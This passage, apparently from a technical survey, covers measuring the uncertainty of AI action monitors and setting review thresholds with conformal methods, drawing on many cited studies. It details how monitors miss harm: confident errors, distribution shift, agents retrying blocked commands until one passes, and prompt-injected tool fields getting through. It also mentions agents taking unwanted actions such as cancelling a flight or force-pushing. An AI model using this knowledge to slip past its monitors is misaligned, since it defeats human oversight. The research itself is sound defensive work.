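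Many companies no longer provide the probabilities. Hsiao found that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 returns them only when reasoning is turned off.

Token probabilities can be uninformative even when they are available. Qi and colleagues had models write an analysis and then a verdict in a structured format. With GPT-4.1-mini, the probability of the verdict token was above 0.999 in more than 99% of cases. With three Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC for errors was between 0.32 and 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

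A likely reason is that the verdict comes after the analysis. Once the model has written that the user gave permission, "no" is almost the only answer that fits. The probability then shows how well the verdict follows from the analysis, which may be mistaken.

Qi and colleagues therefore take their confidence signal from the judge's analysis. They compute the share of reasoning steps that support the verdict, how one-sided the individual findings are, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. A small regression model, fitted on labelled cases, combines these with simpler features such as length. With GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.72 on news summaries (0.37 for token probabilities), 0.74 on general factual claims (0.52) and 0.91 on scientific claims (0.51). But when the judge had to decide whether a text overpromised, the AUROC was only 0.46. Deciding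 whether an instruction to "clean up the PR" permits a force-push seems closer to that task than to checking a claim against a document.

### Agreement between samples, prompts and models

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same monitor can reach different verdicts on the same action. Another way to measure its confidence is to run it several times and take the share of runs that give the majority verdict. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one.

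Agreement among runs is an unreliable signal when the monitor repeats the same mistake, such as misinterpreting a policy, because all ten runs may then agree on the wrong verdict. Whether agreement works better than stated confidence depends on the model. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), agreement among ten samples ranked errors better than stated confidence for Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.91 against 0.88) but worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.87 against 0.90).

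Stated confidence and agreement among samples seem to contain different information. On the mathematics tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), combining them gave an average AUROC of 0.88 at the largest number of samples, compared with 0.81 for stated confidence alone and 0.79 for agreement alone.

Using different prompts or models can reveal errors that repeated runs of one prompt would miss. For example, Hu tested four models on three benchmarks and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In 4 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the swap changed the model from mostly raising false alarms to mostly missing harm, or the reverse.

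Disagreement between models can also come from a fixed difference in strictness. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and OLMo-2-7B flagged 10%, so they must have disagreed on at least 75% of them. Most of that disagreement is weak evidence that any particular item is difficult. Calibrating each model's scores before comparing them would remove some of it.

### Probes and detectors of unfamiliar input

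A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) built probes to measure the uncertainty of judge models. They recorded the models' activations at the last token of each judgement and fitted a linear model to predict from these activations whether the verdict was correct, using the Brier score as the loss. The training data came from about 23,000 pairs of responses with known preferences or correct answers.

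On new correctness judgements from the same source, the probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.13 for stated confidence and 0.21 for agreement among ten samples. The probe used about a tenth as much computation as repeated sampling. But it requires a large set of labelled verdicts and access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

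The probes did worse when the cases became easier. On RewardBench, a benchmark where the judges were usually right, one probe had an ECE of 0.19, against 0.007 for stated confidence. The probe had learned to be cautious on harder cases, while the judge's habitual high confidence happened to fit the easy ones. Radharapu and colleagues also note that their results concern calibration and don't establish that probes rank errors well. (Probes can measure risk instead, in which case a designer might escalate the actions closest to the median probe score, an approach covered in the section on stronger automated checkers.)

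A detector of unfamiliar input checks how closely an action resembles the training data, without using the monitor's verdict. A small model turns the action and its context into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program measures the distance from that embedding to those of the nearest training examples. If 99% of ordinary actions held back from training are within a distance of 0.3, an action at 0.6 counts as unfamiliar. Each check needs only one pass through the model and a search of stored examples.

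Flagging actions that differ from stored examples might catch a strange action with a risk score of 0.03, which a risk threshold would let through. It would also flag most harmless steps in a newly connected email service until the stored examples included some of them. And it could miss the deletion of a production database, because the command may differ from thousands of routine deletions only in the database's name.

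### When the signals disagree about one action

Consider again the force-push after the user says "clean up the PR". Suppose a monitor judges it five times, with these illustrative results:

| Run | Conclusion of the analysis | Verdict | Token probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request covers a force-push | Allow | 0.005 |
| 2 | The request covers a force-push | Allow | 0.005 |
| 3 | The user never mentioned overwriting the shared branch | Block | 0.99 |
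| 4 | The request covers a force-push | Allow | 0.01 |
| 5 | The user never mentioned overwriting the shared branch | Block | 0.99 |

In the first run, the monitor also states 90% confidence in its verdict. The implied probability of harm is 0.5% from the token probability in that run, 10% from the stated confidence, and 40% from the five verdicts. With the costs used in the previous section, the monitor should allow an action when the probability of harm is below 1%. It would therefore allow the force-push if it used the token probability, but send it to review if it used either of the other two signals.

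The token probability is so low because it is conditional on the first run's reading of the request. Averaging the token probabilities over all five runs gives 40%, the same as counting verdicts. Almost all the uncertainty is about which reading a run will produce, and a single run isn't enough to measure that.

The 40% may also be wrong. Five runs are a small sample, so if three of them return "allow", the monitor's long-run rate of returning "allow" could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even a precise rate would only describe the monitor's behaviour. To turn it into a probability of harm, the designer has to check how often past actions with the same split turned out to be harmful. If 8% of past actions with a 3–2 split in favour of "allow" were harmful, the estimate for this one should be about 8%.

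### Tests of self-reported confidence

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models could state calibrated confidence if prompted appropriately. Xiong and colleagues later found that models were often overconfident, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

The best recent models do well on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models could not have known, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

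Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest models. Designers often choose small, fast models like this one as monitors because such models are cheap to run on every action.

Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as an agent on 300 questions and found that its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.25, twice the 0.125 of a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, even though Gemini was more accurate.

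The faithfulness tests involve judging, which is closer to what a monitor does. In these tests, Hsiao also tried a longer prompt that combined the overconfidence warning with an instruction to argue for both verdicts before choosing. Calibration was no better than with the warning alone. With the longer prompt, calibration error ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models weren't consistently better calibrated, and GPT-5.4's error of 9% was about twice GPT-4.1's. But the longer prompt made the older models slightly less accurate and the newer ones slightly more accurate.

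Hsiao also compared stated confidence with token probabilities on four GPT models that judged the quality of summaries. On the more subjective judgements, stated confidence held up better for the two GPT-5 models, and token probabilities held up better for the two older ones. Hu found that token probabilities ranked errors best for all six open-weight models in the *Safety-Flag* tests. Hu's models are older and mostly much smaller, so both results could be right. A designer has to repeat the comparison for their own model and task.

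Guard models, which developers train specifically to detect unsafe content, are the closest of these systems to action monitors. The four that Hu tested had an average ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks with no known overlap with their training data, compared with 0.21 for the general-purpose models. They also raised fewer false alarms, but one missed 35% of harmful items and another missed 50%, partly because some of the harms fell outside the policies they were built to enforce.

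*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often guard models are wrong with a confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard was among the best classifiers but had a high rate of these errors. Such errors limit uncertainty routing, because a monitor that escalates only low-confidence verdicts will never send them to review.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Standard reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards correct answers, so a model gains nothing by expressing doubt. Such training can worsen calibration, according to *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), which describes adding a proper scoring rule to the training objective as a remedy. Under such a rule, a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

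The Brier score, for example, gives a monitor a higher expected penalty for exaggerating its confidence. If a monitor has a 70% chance of being right and states 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 90% raises the penalty to 0.25, and stating 100% raises it to 0.30. A reward based only on the verdict doesn't penalize this exaggeration.

*CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, notes that the position of the estimate determines what information it can use. A confidence stated before the analysis could let the monitor skip a long analysis on easy actions, but it can't reflect anything the analysis would uncover.

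Training doesn't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched its agreement across repeated samples. The experiment failed its pre-registered test, though the paper also reports a fix devised after the results were in. Even a model that learned to match its agreement perfectly would be just as confident as before about the mistakes it makes in every sample.

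An action monitor's training labels would be verdicts that someone has checked. If reviewers routinely approve force-pushes that users didn't want, training with a scoring rule will make the monitor confident that such actions are fine.

### When agents stop, ask or hand over

A model also has to act on its uncertainty. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied how eight models decide whether to carry out their own decision or escalate it to a person. The tasks came from records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers considered a comment toxic. Each model saw a case and the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on similar cases, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

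The authors used the results to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time. A higher estimate means the model escalates more readily.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

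A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Model size doesn't explain the differences, because the larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalates less readily.

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the right confidence threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B how bad each outcome is raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. Also letting it reason first raised the share to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, the two changes together raised it from 65% to 87%.

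DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the stated accuracy and calculate the expected cost. It made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of task it hadn't been trained on. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to calculate whether to escalate, but not how to judge its own accuracy.

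*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when they shouldn't act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair is safe to complete, and the other is identical except for a single problem, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or contradictory records. To pass a pair, an agent has to complete the first task and either refuse the second or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

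The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 59% of those they should have stopped on. They were no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only asked for a report. Pairs involving contradictory evidence were the hardest, and the models got an average of 28% of them right.

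In some cases, the agent recognised the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Asking them about their confidence at the end of the task would not have prevented the cancellation. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had received a tool result that revealed it.

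Other systems apply a fixed threshold to a measured signal instead of letting the agent decide. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposes each action, and a larger one takes over when the uncertainty calculated from the small model's token probabilities exceeds the threshold. One measure of uncertainty is the average negative log probability of the action's tokens. If an action has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the result is (0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69)/3, or 0.34. Another measure averages the entropy at each token, which also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose.

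Piatrashyn and colleagues first tested these signals on 2,411 steps from a text-based game of household tasks, with GPT-5.2 labelling each step as helpful or unhelpful. Average entropy over the action's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.71 for spotting unhelpful steps, compared with 0.60 over the tokens of the preceding reasoning. Measures based on repeated samples took more computation and reached at most 0.67.

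In the full test, the small model (Qwen3-80B) completed 68% of the tasks by itself, and GPT-5.2 completed 78% by itself. Handing only the small model's most uncertain steps to GPT-5.2 raised completion to 81%, with about 15% as many GPT-5.2 calls as using GPT-5.2 alone. Handing over a similar number of steps at random gave 77%. So about nine of the 13 percentage points gained over the small model came from using GPT-5.2 for some of the steps, and about four came from choosing those steps by uncertainty.

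Shaikh proposes a way to hand over before an answer is complete. The method keeps a running probability that the small model will succeed and updates it with Bayes' rule after each token. For instance, a prior of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next signal is three times as common in failed answers as in successful ones, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1, or a probability of 33%. At the last step, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below

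q − γ/L

where q is the larger model's chance of success, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of a wrong answer. Before that, the best threshold also depends on the cost of continuing and on how much the next tokens might reveal.

The test on real models used a simpler version, with a regression on running averages of token signals and one fixed threshold. A 1.5-billion-parameter model attempted 257 programming tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter model as backup. The signal had an AUROC of 0.76 by the end of an answer. Handing tasks over partway through an answer solved 75% of them, compared with 62% for the small model alone, and generated about as many tokens in total, because the small model abandoned answers that were likely to fail.

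The method is vulnerable to confident mistakes. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some wrong answers the same signals as right ones. When 30% of wrong answers were like this, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, yet the system escalated less often.

### What carries over to a separate monitor

A monitor is usually a language model too, so the methods of computing uncertainty apply to it directly. They have to measure how unsure the monitor is about its verdict, whereas ReDAct's signal measures how unsure the agent is about which action to choose.

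Differences in models' escalation thresholds matter most if the prompt tells the monitor to "escalate if unsure", because replacing the model could then drastically change the number of reviews with no change to the written policy. A safer design has the monitor report a number and code compare it with a threshold, because the designer can then set the threshold by weighing the harm from missed problems against the burden of unnecessary reviews.

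The AgentAbstain results are harder to apply to monitors. A monitor has no task of its own to finish, so it may be less likely to continue when it should abstain. But it could have just as much trouble recognising contradictory evidence, and a monitor that receives no tool outputs, such as Anthropic's, wouldn't see the outputs that revealed many of the problems.

A monitor calibrated on a benchmark becomes miscalibrated when harmful actions are much rarer in real use. Half of the items in *Safety-Flag* are harmful. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on it and then moves to a setting where one action in 100 is harmful, with nothing else changed. An action with a score of 0.5 has only a 1% chance of being harmful there, and one with a score of 0.9 has an 8% chance. The order of the scores stays the same, but every threshold based on them is wrong until the designer recalibrates on real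 actions.

Checking the error ranking on real actions is harder because it requires enough known mistakes. Anthropic's test on real cases of overstepping had only about nine misses, too few to show whether an uncertainty signal would have identified them.

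## Setting thresholds with conformal guarantees

Conformal methods can set a reliable threshold for a monitor even if its scores are badly calibrated, for example if a score of 0.9 corresponds to only an 8% chance of harm. They choose the threshold using held-out labelled actions, and they bound the error rate as long as new actions resemble the held-out ones.

### Split conformal prediction with two labels

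Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a monitor with the labels "safe" and "harmful", it has four steps:

1. Hold out some labelled actions that played no part in training the monitor. Suppose there are 99.
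2. For each action, compute the misfit between the monitor's score and the true label, usually as 1 minus the probability that the monitor gave the true label. At a risk score of 0.9, a harmful action has a misfit of 0.1 and a safe action has a misfit of 0.9.
3. Sort the misfits from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of held-out actions and α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 actions and α = 10%, this is the 90th misfit. Call this value, the corrected quantile, q.
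4. For a new action, compute the misfit of each label and output every label whose misfit is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set includes "harmful" for risk scores of at least 0.3 and "safe" for scores of at most 0.7. An action that scores 0.1 gets only "safe", and one that scores 0.9 gets only "harmful". An action that scores 0.5 gets both labels. The monitor can't rule out either label at the chosen error rate, so it should escalate the action.

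If the new action comes from the same source as the other 99, its misfit is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label. This proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely.

The set can also be empty. If q is 0.35, the set includes "harmful" only when the score is at least 0.65 and "safe" only when it is at most 0.35, so an action that scores 0.5 gets neither label. With this measure of misfit, empty sets appear when the monitor is more accurate than the target requires. An empty set always counts as an error, and the method uses the spare error allowance by giving empty sets to the least clear cases. With a different measure, such as the distance to the nearest known examples of each label, an empty set would mean that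 the action resembles neither the harmful examples nor the safe ones. Escalating makes sense in both situations.

The guarantee holds even for a useless monitor, but the sets are then uninformative. If the risk scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, q would be about 0.9 and 80% of actions would get both labels.

With two labels and one risk score, the prediction set depends only on that score. Split conformal prediction therefore determines where the review band begins and ends, but it doesn't supply a separate uncertainty signal.

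### Why harmful actions need their own bound

The 90% target is an average over all actions. If only one action in 100 is harmful, a monitor can meet that target and still miss every harmful one.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email. One test capped the average violation rate across all fields of a tool call at 10%. The measured rate was only 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked "target" field, which holds information such as a recipient or an account number.

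Class-conditional conformal prediction solves this problem by calibrating each label separately. To bound the miss rate for harmful actions at 5%, a designer needs at least 19 harmful calibration cases. With exactly 19, the monitor may allow an action only if its risk score is below all 19 of theirs. A new harmful action is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 1/20 chance of scoring lowest and being allowed.

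With 18 harmful cases, the chance would be 1/19, or 5.3%, so no threshold would meet the 5% limit and the monitor could never allow an action by itself. The smallest possible bound with n harmful cases is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% bound requires at least 99 cases. More cases allow a less extreme threshold. For example, with 199 harmful cases and a 5% limit, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

Calibrating on safe actions in the same way gives an upper threshold that limits wrongful blocks. If the two thresholds are 0.2 and 0.7, the monitor allows actions below 0.2, blocks those above 0.7 and escalates the rest. This is the same kind of review band as before, but its edges come from limits on error rates instead of from costs.

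Another advantage of a bound on the miss rate is that it still holds if harmful actions become rarer or more common, a change that ruins a monitor's calibration. The bound is calculated only from harmful cases, so their frequency doesn't affect it, provided that the harmful actions themselves stay similar.

The same arithmetic applies to each kind of harm. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 calibration cases for fields that hold credentials, and for some models they had none in some data splits. The smallest possible bound for these fields averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They therefore pooled the rarest kinds of field, although a pooled bound can again hide failures in one kind.

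Strict limits also block a lot of useful work. With a 1% limit on violations in target fields, Rahman and colleagues' method had a benign utility (a measure of how much legitimate work gets through) of only 9% to 15%. One method that exceeded the limit reached 43%.

### Average and high-confidence guarantees

The 5% bound is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. If a set of 19 harmful actions happens to contain only obvious ones, the threshold will be too high. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the resulting true miss rate. With 19 cases, there is a 38% chance that it is above 5%, and a 5% chance that it is above 14.6%.

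A designer with only one calibration set may prefer a high-confidence guarantee, under which the true miss rate is within the limit for, say, 95% of possible calibration sets. If a monitor missed exactly 5% of harmful actions, the chance of no misses in m independent cases would be 0.95 to the power m. This falls below 5% at m = 59. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general formula

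m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the limit on the error rate and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Gao uses it for false alarms, but the arithmetic for misses is the same.

| Limit on miss rate | Cases for an average guarantee | Cases for 95% confidence, no misses | Cases for 95% confidence, one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |

By the same formula, a monitor that misses none of 52 harmful actions has a 95% upper bound of about 5.6% on its miss rate. So even if Anthropic's monitor had caught all 52 real cases in its test, that would not have certified a 5% limit.

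Designers who have too few real examples of harmful actions can add artificial ones, for example by asking testers to provoke an agent into causing harm. But the guarantee then covers the kinds of harmful action the testers thought of, and it extends to real ones only if the monitor gives them similar scores.

A threshold with a conformal guarantee may also be useless. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction.

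### Learn-then-Test

Basic conformal methods suit error rates that only rise or only fall as the threshold rises. Lowering the "allow" threshold, for example, can only reduce misses. Lowering the confidence cut-off, however, can raise or lower selective risk, the error rate among the cases the monitor decides by itself, because both the number of errors and the number of cases change. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a method that handles any error rate that can move in either direction.

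The designer lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each one, the method tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit. The p-value is the chance of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly at the limit. The method certifies the threshold if the p-value is small enough.

Testing many candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing is usually more powerful. It starts with the candidate most likely to be safe, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure.

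Suppose the limit is 5%, δ is also 5%, and the designer is choosing how confident a monitor must be to decide without review:

| Confidence cut-off | Cases decided | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 | Passes |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.026 | Passes |
| 0.90 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 0.065 | Fails, so testing stops |
| 0.80 | 400 | 11 | 2.8% | 0.019 | Not tested |

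The designer can use a cut-off of 0.95. The cut-off of 0.90 fails even though its observed error rate is below 5%, because nine errors in 300 are not strong enough evidence that the true rate is also below 5%. The cut-off of 0.80 would have passed if tested alone, but the procedure stops before testing it. With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value would have to be at most 0.0125, and no cut-off would pass.

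With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the method certifies has a true error rate within the limit. The designer may then choose among them by any other criterion, such as the number of reviews. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

The candidates can be system prompts instead of thresholds. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for a system prompt that certifiably keeps a guardrail language model's rate of missed attacks below the limit. Among the prompts that qualify, it aims to find the one that lets through the most harmless requests. Calibrate-Then-Delegate, a system covered in a later section, also uses Learn-then-Test to set its threshold.

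### Escalating until the judges agree with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses fixed-sequence testing in a cascade of language models that judge which of two texts is better. Mistral-7B judges first. If it isn't confident enough, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 isn't confident enough. If GPT-4 isn't either, the system abstains. The aim is for its verdicts to match the majority of human annotators at a rate the user chooses.

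Jung and colleagues measure each judge's confidence by prompting it up to five times, each time with a few examples of annotators' choices, and averaging the probabilities. They calibrate each judge on the cases that the earlier judges passed on to it. With three judges, each test uses a third of δ. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

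The main tests used 500 calibration cases and δ = 10%, and repeated the process on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Task | Target agreement | Share of cases decided | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The success rates match the guaranteed 90%. On the chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 80% agreement, the cascade decided 79.1% of cases, and the two cheaper models made 88.1% of those decisions.

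Jung and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the chatbot answers without the hypothesis test, using the lowest confidence cut-off at which the observed error rate was within the limit. GPT-4 then decided 60.9% of cases, similar to the cascade, but met the 85% target in only 54.4% of splits.

Human annotators also agreed with one another less often on the cases where the cascade abstained (82% against 90%). Some of the cascade's uncertainty therefore reflected disagreement among people, which a single human reviewer would not settle.

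A designer can't apply this guarantee unchanged to an action monitor, because it counts misses and false alarms equally. The designer would have to test for misses separately, using only harmful cases, and would again need dozens or hundreds of them.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes a similar method called confidence-interval calibration. For each candidate threshold, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers. It then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the limit.

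The choice of bound makes a large difference. The Hoeffding bound is the observed error rate plus √(log(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of accepted answers. With four errors in 200 accepted answers and δ = 5%, it gives 10.7%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives 4.5% for the same data.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on 100 splits of TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with a 5% limit on errors. Six of the models had no acceptable threshold in any split with the Hoeffding bound, while four of the seven had one in every split with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Qwen2.5-14B, which was wrong on 8.8% of all questions, could answer 62% of them with an error rate of 4.0%. Vicuna-7B was wrong on 16.9% of all questions, and the method reported the 5% limit as unattainable for it in 99 of the 100 splits.

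The proof divides δ among a fixed list of thresholds, but the algorithm used in the experiments tests every score in the calibration data at the full δ and keeps the last one that passes. Dong and Shinnou call this fixed-sequence testing, but the algorithm continues after the first failure, which fixed-sequence testing doesn't allow. In the table of cut-offs above, it would choose 0.80. The measured error rates were usually below the limits, but the theorem doesn't cover the thresholds that produced them.

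### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

All these guarantees assume that new actions come from the same source as the calibration cases. For a monitor of AI agents, at least three things can break this assumption.

After an update, an agent may use different tools or replace ten short commands with one long script. When Chen and colleagues moved their monitor to an unfamiliar email service, its miss rate rose from 5% to 8%, so a 5% guarantee based on the familiar sources would have failed there. The designer needs new harmful cases after each update, and these are hard to collect if the updated agent rarely does harm.

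A change of source doesn't always break the guarantee. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The cascade still met the 85% target in 91.0% of splits, although it decided only 55.4% of cases. But in Gao's tests on agents, two monitors with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

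**Actions in a session depend on each other.** An agent that has misunderstood its task may repeat the same mistake 50 times. A calibration set of 1,000 actions from 20 sessions may therefore contain little more information than 20 independent cases. The average guarantee requires only exchangeability, but the high-confidence guarantee also requires independence, as Gao points out. One of Gao's test sets had only 23 independent safe cases. Certifying a 10% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence takes 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

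Errors also accumulate over a session. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of safe actions, and the errors are independent, a session with ten safe actions has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. To limit the share of sessions with a false alarm, rather than the share of actions, the designer can calibrate the threshold on the highest risk score among the safe actions in each session.

*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) avoids the problem of dependent steps by calibrating on whole episodes. Its system works like ReDAct, with a small model on a local device handing uncertain steps to a larger one in the cloud, but adds a second threshold for when the small model should stop reasoning. Each calibration episode provides one measure of success and one of how often the small model deferred. The system uses Learn-then-Test to search for a pair of thresholds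 that keeps both measures within limits.

One test required the system to solve more than 69% of programming problems while deferring on at most 70% of them, with 90% confidence. With 45 candidate pairs, each p-value had to be below 0.10/45, or 0.0022. In one split with 154 calibration problems, the small model alone solved 119 (77%), which was not enough (p = 0.013). The system with deferral solved 123 (80%) and passed (p = 0.0018).

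Averaged over 50 splits, the system solved 71% of the held-out problems and deferred on 35% of them. The small model solved 72% with full reasoning and no deferral, so the benefit in this test was shorter reasoning, with 422 tokens per problem instead of 1,183. Farzaneh and Simeone report that long reasoning can make the small model more confident in wrong actions and so fail to defer. A threshold calibrated with one reasoning limit may therefore not work with another.

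The guarantee assumes that whole episodes are independent and come from the same source. It concerns average success and deferral, so it doesn't bound the rate of harmful actions. An action monitor would need independent episodes that contain harm, and 299 of these are harder to find than 299 harmful actions.

**The agent adapts to the monitor.** When a monitor blocks a command, the agent may try others until one passes. The commands that follow a block then differ from those in a calibration set recorded without blocking. This can happen even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive. A later section covers attackers who deliberately choose actions that the monitor scores inaccurately.

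### What weighted and adaptive methods repair

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in the mix of actions. If database commands were 10% of the calibration actions but are 30% of new ones, each database command in the calibration set gets a weight of 3, and every other action gets a weight of about 0.78. The method then takes the quantile of the weighted misfits. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the chance that a given action is harmful hasn't changed. It can't help with a tool that doesn't appear in the calibration set, because it has no actions from that tool to reweight.

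For gradual change, the designer can give recent cases more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates state that coverage then falls below its target by at most twice the weighted average shift, where each calibration case's shift measures how much the distribution has changed since that case, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every case has a shift of 0.02, a 95% guarantee becomes about 91%. But nobody knows the shifts in practice, so the bound is more useful as a reason to favor recent data than as a numerical guarantee.

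Weighting also reduces the effective number of cases. A designer who has 100 harmful cases but uses only the latest 20 can't get a bound below 1/21, or 4.8%.

Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold during use. With a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the error rate used to set the threshold by 0.0095, which makes the monitor stricter. Each harmful action the monitor catches raises that rate by 0.0005. These adjustments balance at 19 catches per miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 5% even if the actions change.

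*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive thresholds on language tasks. When the data changed over time, fixed thresholds exceeded the error limit in 15 of 25 configurations and adaptive ones in only one. But when the system moved to a different dataset, both exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs. The model was wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, which adjusting a threshold couldn't make up for, and the few runs that met the 10% limit abstained on nearly everything.

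Adaptive methods also need feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), which includes a test on prompts rewritten to evade a safety monitor, notes that adaptive conformal inference uses the true label after every prediction and that human labels can be expensive in deployment. For an action monitor, the missing labels are mostly for allowed actions, which nobody reviews. If the system assumes that unreviewed actions were correctly allowed, each harmful action it misses makes the monitor slightly more lenient.

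Checking a random sample of allowed actions would supply some of the missing labels, but slowly. If 1% of actions are harmful and the monitor misses 5% of those, about one in 2,000 allowed actions is harmful. A sample of 200 would contain no harmful actions about 90% of the time.

Even with perfect feedback, the guarantee applies only to a long-run average. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related method, conformal decision theory, which controls long-run risk without assumptions about where the cases come from. Such a guarantee allows several misses in a row, as long as enough correct decisions follow. Making the threshold stricter afterwards can't undo an irreversible miss, such as deleting a production database that has no backup.

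## Sending uncertain actions to a stronger automated checker

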